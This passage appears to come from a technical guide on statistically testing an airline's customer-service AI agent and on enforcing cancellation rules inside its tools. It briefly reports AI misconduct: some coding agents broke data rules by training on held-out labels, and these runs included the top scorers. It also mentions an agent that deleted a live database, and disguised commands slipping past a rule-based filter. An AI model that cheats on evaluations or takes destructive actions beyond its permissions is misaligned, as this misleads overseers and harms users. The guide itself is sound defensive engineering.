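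The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Miller recommends it for benchmarks with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated thousands of small benchmarks for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller benchmarks. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95%. The objection applies to the airline, which has only 50 tasks.

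The Wilson formula needs independent passes and failures, so it suits repeated runs of one task or a single run of each unrelated task. For a suite with several runs per task, the team needs to use the task averages instead. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for clusters also gives intervals that are too narrow on small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian model that accounts for the clusters. Keller and colleagues use a related approach, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. According to NIST, this approach often gives narrower intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

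### Comparing two versions task by task

Suppose the airline runs its old and new versions ten times on each of six tasks, with these invented results.

| Task | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 100% | +10 |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| 4 | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| 6 | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| Average | 58% | 68% | +10 |

If the team calculates a standard error for each average and combines the two, the 10-point gain has a standard error of about 20 points. Nearly all of that comes from some tasks being much harder than others, which affects both versions alike. A *paired* comparison removes this effect by using only the last column, where the six differences have a standard error of 5.8 points.

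Even so, six tasks are too few to tell whether the gain is real. The multiplier 1.96 assumes a large sample. For six tasks, the t distribution gives 2.57, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −5 to +25 points. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) uses 15 tasks with five runs of each, and likewise calculates the interval for the difference itself instead of checking whether two separate intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two versions are equally good. In the airline's table, the intervals are wide because each average is uncertain by dozens of points, mostly for a reason the two versions share.

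In general, pairing reduces the variance by twice the covariance of the two versions' scores:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Pairing helps more when the versions agree more on which tasks are hard. If two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance by the formula, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller uses this example but states that the cut is a third, which would require a correlation of about 0.33.

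Wang measured how much this matters in practice by comparing every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models that each get about half the questions right must differ by the following amounts for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run per question | 11 points |
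| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

Pairing and repetition work much better together than separately. Pairing removes most of the data noise, because models of similar ability find similar questions hard. The remaining noise is mostly prediction noise, which repeated runs can reduce. Wang found this pattern on most benchmarks at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.

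Zhou and colleagues found that repetition helps little, but their 14% limit applies to the score of one model, where most of the variation comes from the difficulty of the problems. In a paired comparison of two similar versions, most of that variation cancels out. They also used a low temperature, which left less prediction noise for repetition to remove. An airline that wants one success rate for its launch should therefore mainly add more tasks, while a team testing a small change to the instructions should do more repeated runs.

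Wang also reports that in a paired comparison with one run per task, the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single score, √(p(1 − p) / n). With n = 50 tasks and a success rate p near 80%, that is about 5.7 points, so a difference of less than 11 points could easily be due to chance. This approximation fits programming and mathematics benchmarks well, but Wang tested only benchmarks that mark answers as correct or incorrect and did not adjust for clusters.

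A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. Wang gives the example of two models that get 60% and 61% on every question. With enough runs, a team can be sure that the second is better, but the gain may not justify switching. Before it looks at the results, the airline should decide how large a gain would change its choice.

### Calculating the number of runs

Once the team has chosen that gain, it can work out how many runs it needs. The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and to require an 80% chance, or *power*, of finding a real difference of the chosen size. Bjarnason and colleagues use this formula for their tests of coding agents:

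Runs per agent = 2 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ )²

Here Δ is the smallest gain worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of the whole suite's score from one full run to the next. Its median in the study was 1.5 points. To detect a gain of 2 points, each agent needs 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8 runs of every task, rounded up to 9. A gain of 1 point needs 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

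| Gain to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Those figures come from a suite of 500 tasks, so running every task nine times with each of two agents takes 9,000 runs. A smaller suite has a larger σ. If the airline's agent varied as much on each task, σ would be 4.7 points with 50 tasks, and the team would need to run every task almost 90 times with each agent to detect a 2-point gain, which is again about 9,000 runs in total.

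A few repeats of a whole suite also give a poor estimate of σ. Calculating the variance between runs for each task, averaging these variances to get σ_w², and taking √(σ_w² / n) gives a much better one. In a simulation by Wang with 100 tasks and five runs of each, the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual tasks.

The bigger limitation is that this calculation ignores data noise. Nine runs can show that one agent beats another by 2 points on those 500 tasks, but another 500 might give a different answer. Miller's formula for the number of tasks includes both kinds of noise:

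n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ_A² / K_A + σ_B² / K_B ) / Δ²

σ_A² and σ_B² are the prediction noise of versions A and B, and K_A and K_B are their numbers of runs per task. The new term, ω², is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the versions. It is zero if the change helps equally on every task, and large if it helps on some tasks and hurts on others. With ω² = 1/9 and no prediction noise, Miller finds that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference.

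The formula can also be solved for the smallest difference that a suite can reliably detect. The next table gives this difference for the airline's 50 tasks, with σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6 as in Miller's example. For two very different agents, it uses Miller's ω² of 1/9, meaning the true difference typically varies by 33 points from task to task. For two similar versions, the assumed variation is 10 points.

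| Runs of each task, per version | Two very different agents | Two similar versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 points | 23 points |
| 5 | 17 points | 11 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| Unlimited | 13 points | 4 points |

When comparing very different agents, most of the benefit comes from the first five runs, and after that only adding more tasks would help much. Ten runs are clearly worthwhile when comparing similar versions, but even unlimited runs of 50 tasks can't reliably detect a 2-point gain that would carry over to new customers.

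Real benchmarks have similar limits. *OpenGameEval* ran 13 models 16 times on each of 84 tasks, for a total of 17,472 runs. Even so, the smallest difference it could detect between two models was about 9.2 points for the median pair, and ranged from 6.2 to 11.7 across pairs.

The airline could start with three runs of each task for both versions, which takes 300 runs. It can then estimate the variances from these runs and use the formula to check whether the suite can detect the gain it cares about. If it can't, the airline can add runs or tasks, whichever would help more according to the estimates, or accept that the suite can detect only large changes.

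### Why a lower temperature doesn't solve the problem

Where a model allows the temperature to be changed, Miller advises against lowering it to reduce prediction noise, unless the agent will also run at the lower temperature.

If a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at a temperature of one, then σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6, so the total variance with one run per question is 1/4. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The prediction noise, σ_w², falls to 0, but σ_b² triples to 1/4. The total variance with one run per question is therefore still 1/4, and more runs can no longer reduce it.

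Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests how well models predict what short programs do. Prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total noise was about equal at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also change the success rate. In another of Miller's examples, the chances of a correct answer are spread between 1/3 and 1, and the average is 67% at a temperature of one and 75% at zero. Real agents can do worse at zero. DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent harness, one of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at zero. A team that lowered the temperature to get a steadier measurement would have underestimated its success rate by 11 points.

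As an alternative for simple questions, Miller suggests reading the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which removes prediction noise without changing the model's behaviour. This works when the whole answer is one token, but not when an agent needs a long series of messages and tool calls, so the airline has to run the tasks repeatedly.

### Fifty-two identical runs of one job

A team often cares more about a single job than about a suite. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, September 2026) reports 584 runs of coding agents on one such job. Each agent had to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The researchers scored each delivered program on a million flights the agent never saw. The score, known as AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The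 starting program scored 0.7148.

The main experiment combined three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times under fixed settings. Among runs that followed the rules, the best and worst agents' averages differed by 0.0095, which is less than the standard deviation of the median agent's own results (0.0107). If a team had run two agents with the same model three times each and compared the averages, the weaker agent would have appeared better in 28% to 44% of cases.

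Telling two harnesses apart on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. These figures are based on the largest gaps the researchers observed, so a comparison chosen in advance might need more. Moving to a larger model in the same family made a clearer difference, detectable with about 21 runs of each model. Even so, the smaller model won 28% of single-run comparisons. The researchers ran the two models on consecutive days, so a change at the provider could have contributed to the difference. The airline can reduce this risk by alternating runs of its old and new versions.

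Getting a good program took far fewer runs than ranking the agents. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst agents. Keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. Low scores rose much more than high ones, so the main benefit was protection against an unlucky attempt.

The gains were smaller on later data. The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, the same year as the hidden test flights. On a million flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program, and the benefit of taking the best of three fell to 0.0022. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka designed the selection rule after scoring the runs, and they studied only one job. Other teams can therefore expect the same pattern with different numbers.

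A team that keeps only the highest-scoring run may also be choosing one that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Five trained their program on labelled flights that were meant only for checking it. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were scoring, so the prediction for one flight depended on the others. Excluding these ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the gap between the agents' averages.

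At that rate, about 9% of sets of three attempts would contain a rule-breaking run, and about 28% of sets of ten. More attempts therefore make it more likely that the top-scoring program broke the rules. The researchers' selection rule rejects every rule-breaking program before comparing scores. With three attempts, the estimated chance that at least one followed the rules was at least 99.88%.

The researchers found the violations by tracing how each delivered program used the data and reading every suspicious case. This method could miss kinds of cheating they had not thought of. They recommend preventing violations where possible. For example, an agent can't train on the labels if it can reach them only through a program that returns a score.

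## Deciding which actions should not depend on the model

Even if the airline's agent refuses the forbidden cancellation in all 300 of its test runs, the fault may remain. An agent that cancels wrongly in one conversation out of 200 still has a 22% chance of passing all 300 runs. Before the team leaves an action to the model, it has to know what error rate the test results can rule out, and how many customers that rate would affect.

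### What a clean record rules out

If the agent fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation comes from taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so np is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has never seen a certain complication may not have operated often enough to see it.

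The table applies the limit to an airline that receives 2,000 cancellation requests a day, an invented figure.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Wrong cancellations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 520 |
| 59 | 5% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

An error rate of 0.1% means two wrong cancellations a day, or about 730 a year. To show that the agent makes no more than one a year, the team would need about 2.2 million runs without an error, and would have to start again after every change to the model or the instructions.

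The limit doesn't predict how often the agent will fail. Taneja and Weber (2026) point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, but the chance that the eleventh run fails is only about 8% if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The test can also reject a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% easily meets a 1% target but has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. A team that wants to allow one failure should decide that in advance and plan for about 475 runs.

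The team learns more from each run if it tests only requests that could lead to a forbidden cancellation. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 daily requests come from customers who are not entitled to cancel. If the team runs 300 typical requests, about 75 will come from these customers. Even if the team sees no errors, the error rate for these customers could still be as high as 4%, or 20 wrong cancellations a day. If all 300 requests come from these customers and the team sees no errors, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or five a day.

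Testing works well for common failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly a clean record on 520 prompts favours a lower failure rate over one twice as high. The record is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so when failures are rare, a clean test of this size is weak evidence for the lower rate.

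### When 300 runs count as ten

The rule of three assumes that each run is an independent draw from the requests customers make, and published test counts often don't meet this assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that the model had attempted 30 times each, so neither can be used directly in the formula.

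The agent described earlier always fails on two of 25 equally common wordings, an error rate of 8%. If the team picks ten of those wordings at random and runs each 30 times, there is a 35% chance that it picks neither of the bad ones and all 300 runs are clean. If the team drew a new wording at random for every run, the chance of 300 clean runs would be practically zero. For a fault that depends on the wording, 30 runs of each of ten wordings amount to only about ten tests, for the same reason that clustering widens a confidence interval.

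Live use under supervision could supply far more varied requests. For example, staff could approve each cancellation until the agent had a long clean record. But Taneja and Weber, who work for Pheo, which makes software for controlling agents' actions, point out that this record reflects the agent and its reviewers together, so it does not measure how often the agent will fail after the reviewers leave. They know of no way to work this out from the approvals alone.

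### Live requests differ from test tasks

Even a large, varied test suite supports conclusions only about requests like those in it. A suite written in a quiet month may include no customers stranded by a storm, with trips partly flown, partly cancelled and partly rebooked. Requests also change as customers learn what works. If someone posts a phrase online that gets the agent to cancel, a rare request can quickly become common.

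Replaying real conversations narrows the gap. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's researchers have a new model continue conversations that earlier users began. It is still hard to simulate enough conversations and to recognise the failures in them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses precision when failures are very rare.

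Replay is harder with agents because their new tool calls have no recorded responses. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with simulated customers and made-up tool responses. Running 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, and these tests have exposed failed tool calls before customers encountered them. Nubank uses the simulation to screen changes but still bases release decisions on results with real customers.

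Statistical methods can also use a small test to forecast failures among many more requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each request's probability of causing a failure, even if it has not caused one yet. They fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to a much larger number of requests. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. This is useful for finding dangerous requests early, but with an error of a factor of ten, a forecast of two wrong cancellations a day could mean twenty.

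Another method is *importance sampling*, in which researchers draw replies from a model that misbehaves more often, then reweight the results to estimate how often the original model misbehaves. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports accurate estimates from fewer samples. However, few airlines could build the misbehaving model. The method also needs a language model to judge the replies, which brings back the judge errors that the team already has to correct for.

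### What engineers concluded in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced the same testing problem decades ago. Some flight systems must have a failure probability of at most about one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA calculated how long it would take to test for this. If the limit applies to a ten-hour flight, a system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

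Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an engineer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing, it has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without a failure. Past success with similar programs adds some confidence, but far less than is needed to show that a program meets a one-in-a-billion failure requirement.

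The airline's problem is easier in some respects, because the airline doesn't need a failure rate of one in a billion and can run thousands of test conversations at once. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the one-in-a-billion standard takes only 16 days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini add that they never set a numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible by then, but engineers still had to trust the test equipment and the program that judged the results. For the airline, a grader that misses half of all forbidden cancellations would double the failure rate that 30,000 clean runs can't rule out, from 0.01% to 0.02%.

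The airline's problem is harder in another respect. Butler and Finelli assumed that the probability of failure per input stays constant, and noted that testing would take even longer if it did not. That probability can change when a provider updates a hosted model. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers have to build up confidence in the repaired program again. The same applies when someone adds a sentence to an agent's instructions to fix its behaviour.

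If a second model reviews the first and each misses 1% of forbidden cancellations, together they miss 0.01% only if their errors are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the independence assumption on 27 separately written versions of one program. Over a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others for every version. A convincing but irrelevant story about an illness could likewise mislead both models, so the airline would have to measure how often they fail together.

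Littlewood and Strigini's most useful advice, from 1993, is to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on a claim nobody can test. They recommend putting critical functions in simple, separate parts, and cite UK nuclear industry guidance under which engineers could never assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Plants that needed a lower probability had to add separate protection.

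This advice suits a cancellation rule, which depends on only six yes-or-no facts: the four grounds for cancelling, whether the customer has flown any part of the trip, and whether the customer has confirmed. If the code is deterministic and uses nothing else, 2⁶ = 64 tests cover every decision it can make. No number of runs can cover every decision the model might make. The tests still can't show that the booking time in the database is correct or that the managers chose the right rule. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about mathematical proofs, which apply to a formal description and not to the world it describes.

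### Sorting actions by consequence and decidability

The team can't write a rule for everything the agent does, so it has to decide where rules matter most. It can sort the actions in five steps:

1. List every action the agent can take. Split an action if its consequences or rules differ between cases, as they do for a refund the customer is owed and a refund offered as goodwill.
2. Estimate the cost of one error to the customer and to the airline.
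3. Decide whether the airline can undo the error, and whether anyone would notice in time.
4. Multiply the cost by the daily volume and by the highest error rate that the tests have not ruled out.
5. Check whether code can decide the rule from recorded state. Two programmers who see only the database and the clock should reach the same answer in every case.

Suppose a wrong seat change costs $5 to fix and a wrong cancellation costs $300, and the agent made no errors in 300 independent test runs of each. At a 1% error rate, mistakes would cost $50 a day on 1,000 daily seat changes and $6,000 a day on 2,000 daily cancellation requests. The model's error rate may be much lower than 1%, but the tests haven't shown that it is.

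The multiplication follows a standard definition of risk, probability times severity, which Rabanser and colleagues use to score agents' safety violations. But it can make a rare disaster look acceptable, because a very small probability cancels out a very large loss, so the team should treat irreversible errors separately. Taneja and Weber do this in their system, which sorts agents' actions on computers into 33 classes. They propose 29 clean runs before an agent may edit documentation unsupervised, 59 before it may run ordinary commands and 149 before it may change important program code. For 13 classes, including deleting data and changing access rights, no number of clean runs is enough, because a good record doesn't make the action reversible. The exact thresholds are suggestions, and Taneja and Weber call them minimums because an agent's actions are not independent.

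The answers lead to one of four treatments.

| Cost of an error | Can code decide the rule from records? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low, or easy to undo | Yes or no | Leave to the model |
| High, or hard to undo | Yes | Enforce in code |
| High, or hard to undo | No, but a trained person can judge | Ask a person |
| High, or hard to undo | No, and no person can check it reliably | Do not offer |

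"Do not offer" also suits any powerful action the agent's job doesn't require. For example, the Replit agent could delete a live database only because it had access to one.

### The airline agent's actions

| Action | Likely error | Can code decide from records? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | The customer misses a suitable flight, but no booking changes | No, preferences vary | Leave to the model |
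| Answer a question | The customer relies on wrong information | Only fees, dates and amounts | Leave to the model, with figures from a lookup tool |
| Change a seat at no charge | The customer gets the wrong seat, which the agent can usually change back | Yes | Leave to the model |
| Cancel a recent booking, a business-class ticket or a flight the airline has cancelled | The customer loses the trip, or the airline loses the fare | Yes | Enforce in code |
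| Cancel because of an insured illness | The same | No, the reason comes from the customer | Ask a person |
| Refund the amount due after an allowed cancellation | The airline pays the wrong sum and may not get it back | Yes | Enforce in code |
| Refund as goodwill | The same | No | Ask a person |
| Refund to a different card | A fraudster gets the money | No | Do not offer |

Cancellation appears twice because code can check every ground except insurance against the records. If the insurer sends the airline an approved claim, the approval enters the records too, and code can handle that cancellation instead of staff.

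Answers to questions change nothing in the database, but they need more care than their place in the table suggests. A tribunal in British Columbia has confirmed that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell customers, according to an American Bar Association article that Rabanser and colleagues cite. Code can supply the fee for an extra bag, but the model still has to explain when the fee applies, so the airline should keep measuring the accuracy of the model's explanations through repeated runs.

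The treatment can also change if the airline makes an error easier to undo. A seat change becomes hard to reverse once another customer takes the old seat. If the booking system holds the old seat for half an hour, the first customer has time to notice a mistake.

The number of requests limits how often the agent can ask a person for approval. Reviewing 2,000 cancellation requests a day at two minutes each would take staff about 67 hours, while reviewing only the 100 insurance cases would take a little over three. People also stop reading requests when they have to approve too many. In Taneja and Weber's experiment, an agent followed 53 sets of instructions for installing and using software, and their system interrupted it 3.2 times per set. Letting ordinary commands through would have cut this to 0.5, leaving only interruptions for actions that need approval however clean the agent's record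 is.

### The case against too much fixed code

Rules can't cover every reasonable request. Suppose a fault on the airline's website books a customer twice on the same flight, and she notices three days later. None of the four grounds applies to the duplicate, so the code won't cancel it. A model that read the booking history might have identified the error. Littlewood and Strigini noted a similar trade-off in 1993, writing that building a system in hardware could restrain its complexity but would also reduce what it could do.

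Rules also need upkeep, and each repair can cause new errors. Taneja and Weber report that one rule in their system blocked harmless installation commands on three separate occasions because of a web address elsewhere in the text. Another rule blocked an agent from writing a file because it contained a dangerous command. The system also missed dangerous commands. When Taneja and Weber disguised such commands in eight ways, it recognised an average of 52%. It recognised none of the three cases in which the agent downloaded a program in one command and ran it in another.

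These results are a good argument against writing rules for free-form commands, which can be written in endless equivalent ways. They matter less for the airline, whose cancellation tool accepts only a booking number and can look up the same record however the customer phrases the request. Rules for free-form commands can still be worth having. In the experiment with 53 sets of instructions, the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23, and the system stopped it every time. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, the true success rate could be as low as 88%.

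A rule in the cancellation tool would catch mistakes by both the agent and the airline's present staff, so it is useful even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than they do. Littlewood and Strigini accept that surgical robots might reduce risk without being very reliable, because human surgeons also fail. Likewise, if staff wrongly cancel 0.5% of bookings and the agent 0.1%, customers are better off with the agent. That supports using the agent, but it isn't a reason to leave out the rule.

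Flexibility has little value where the rule is clear and the airline wants it applied to everyone, because putting the rule in code only stops the model from breaking it. Flexibility is much more valuable in cases like the duplicate booking. The tool should refuse these too, but the agent should then pass the customer to an employee who can override the refusal and record why. If employees often override a rule for the same reason, the managers can add an exception to the code. If the reasons vary too much for that, a person should handle the action.

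## Writing tools that enforce their own rules

When code can check a rule against the records, the rule is usually best enforced inside the tool that performs the action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) contrasts a permissive tool, which executes any well-formed call, with a *self-enforcing* tool, which checks the operator's rules itself and refuses a forbidden call without changing anything. When Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini, a small older model, on the airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*, 78% of its failures were silent.

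A permissive cancellation tool can be very short:

```
cancel_reservation(booking_number):
    booking = find(booking_number)
    if booking is missing: return an error
    booking.status = "cancelled"
```

It checks only that the booking exists. Some real booking systems check more. According to *Cancel reservations and insurance policies v3.2*, in Booking.com's developer documentation, a hotel reservation can be cancelled only while its status is `booked`, and an attempt to cancel anything ineligible returns an error.

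### Rewriting the tool

The permissive tool has the one good property that it can cancel only one booking at a time. A developer in a hurry might instead let the agent run any database query, or any command in a shell (a program that executes typed commands). A single mistaken call could then cancel every booking. Rules for free-form commands also work poorly. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' calls against formal rules. In tests with deliberate attacks, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools such as general shell commands. The system had to stop every such call because it could not model their effects. The airline should therefore write a narrow tool for each business action.

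Each argument needs a type stricter than "text". If booking numbers always have six characters, all letters or digits, the tool can reject "all" or an empty value, which badly written code might match to every record. The tool should also accept only real dates and cabins that the airline sells.

The tool should not require the model to supply anything the code can look up. If the customer's identity is an argument, the model can pass the wrong one, perhaps because the customer typed somebody else's name. The tool should take the identity from the login session on the airline's server and compare it with the booking's owner. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists this error, traditionally called the *confused deputy*, among the main threats to agents. A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of the wrong person. When Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen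 models on *τ²-Bench*, their system stopped 1,702 calls, 268 of which concerned something the customer did not own.

The tool should take the facts for the cancellation rule from the records too. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration of policy-enforcement software, includes a customer who claims to have booked this morning when the record shows the booking was made 13 days ago, and another who lies about having insurance. If the tool took `hours_since_booking` as an argument, a model that accepted the first customer's claim would pass it a false value. In a worked case from *LedgerAgent* (2026), the model's call contains only a booking number, and the record contains the facts needed to refuse it: a basic economy fare, a booking more than 24 hours old, no insurance, and no flight cancelled by the airline.

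With the ownership check and the cancellation rule added, the tool looks like this:

```
cancel_reservation(booking_number):
    booking = find(booking_number)
    if booking is missing or booking.owner ≠ session.customer:
        refuse "no such booking"
    if the customer has flown any part of it: refuse "pass to staff"
    allowed = booking is under 24 hours old
              or the airline cancelled the flight
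              or the cabin is business
              or the insurer has approved a claim
    if not allowed and booking has insurance: refuse "pass to staff"
    if not allowed: refuse "no ground applies"
    booking.status = "cancelled"
```

The tool gives the same answer when a booking doesn't exist as when it belongs to someone else, so nobody can use it to discover which booking numbers exist. The other reasons it returns help the model give the customer an accurate explanation. If a field such as the booking time is missing, the tool should stop with an error, because code that treats a missing value as zero or false can approve a cancellation by accident.

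A check that receives only the call's arguments could not do this. *PolicyGuard* (2026) sorts the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A tool that reads the database can do the lookups itself, but checking that the customer agreed to the cancellation needs a separate confirmation step.

This version also leaves a gap between the check and the write. Suppose two cancellation requests for the same booking arrive at almost the same moment. Both find an active booking and pass the checks, so both may start a refund. A database *transaction* closes the gap. It groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, and the tool can lock the booking until they finish. Alternatively, every record can have a revision number that changes with each edit. Wix's *cancel reservation* function for restaurant bookings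 takes the reservation's revision number along with its ID, which lets a server reject a request based on an out-of-date copy.

The tool should also determine the refund amount, because a model may add up the fares wrongly or a persistent customer may talk it into a larger sum. The tool can calculate the amount from the payment records and send it to the original card, so it needs no arguments for the amount or the card.

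Finally, the tool needs limits, because the rules or the records may be wrong. If a faulty update marks every flight on a route as cancelled by the airline, the code will correctly apply the rule to false data and refund everyone who asks. Limits on the size of each refund, each customer's cancellations per day and the agent's total refunds per hour keep the loss small until someone notices. The tool has to track these totals in the database, because a customer can get around a per-conversation limit by starting a new conversation.

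```
cancel_reservation(booking_number):
    begin transaction
        find and lock the booking
        check the owner, the status and the cancellation rule
        amount = refund_due(booking)
        if amount or recent totals exceed a limit: refuse "pass to staff"
        booking.status = "cancelled"
        save a refund order for amount
    end transaction
```

The agent can bypass the tool's rules if it can reach the database another way. The tool should run under an account that can cancel bookings and save refund orders but can't delete tables or edit fares, and the account's password should be stored where the model can't read it. Commercial services support this kind of restriction. Host Tools, which makes software for holiday rentals, says in *Cancel Reservation* that changing reservations requires a specific permission. The payment company Stripe advises developers in *Advanced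 error handling* to use a restricted key with only the permissions their requests need. With credentials like these, a programming error in the tool can still cancel the wrong booking, but it can't wipe the database as the Replit agent did.

### A refund that times out

The transaction saves a refund order but doesn't pay the refund, because the money moves through a payment company outside the airline's database. A separate program sends the order to that company, and the connection can fail.

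Suppose a customer paid $600 for two bookings, a $240 economy ticket and a $360 business-class ticket, and cancels the economy ticket the next morning. The payment company makes the refund, but the connection drops before the airline's program receives the reply. The program can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost. If it gives up, the customer may never get the money, and if it tries again, the airline may pay twice.

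An *idempotency key* solves this problem. It is a unique label that the program attaches to the request and reuses for every retry, so the payment company can recognise a repeat. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once.

| Event | Without a key | With the same key on both requests |
|---|---|---|
| The program requests the refund | The company pays $240 | The company pays $240 and saves the result under the key |
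| The connection drops | The program gets no reply | The program gets no reply |
| The program tries again | The company pays another $240 | The company finds the key and returns the saved result |
| Total paid | $480 | $240 |

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes this mechanism. The server saves the first result for each key, whether the request succeeded or failed, and returns an error if a later request uses the same key with different details. Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and would then treat a request with that key as new. If the outcome is still unknown by then, Stripe tells developers to stop retrying and look up what happened. It gives similar advice after a 500 server error, when the payment may or may not have gone through. The airline should therefore also enforce a limit of one refund per cancellation in its own database.

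Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether capable models can handle this by checking whether an action, such as the refund, has already taken effect before they try again. Li used nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work, injected faults, and counted how often an action took effect more than once. In one part of the study, Li tested four of the models first with the tools as supplied, only a few of which accepted keys, and then with keys available wherever a repeat could do harm.

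| Fault | Duplicates, tools as supplied | Duplicates, keys available |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The server reported an error although the action took effect | 21% | 6% |
| The action took effect only after the agent had stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch took effect before a timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

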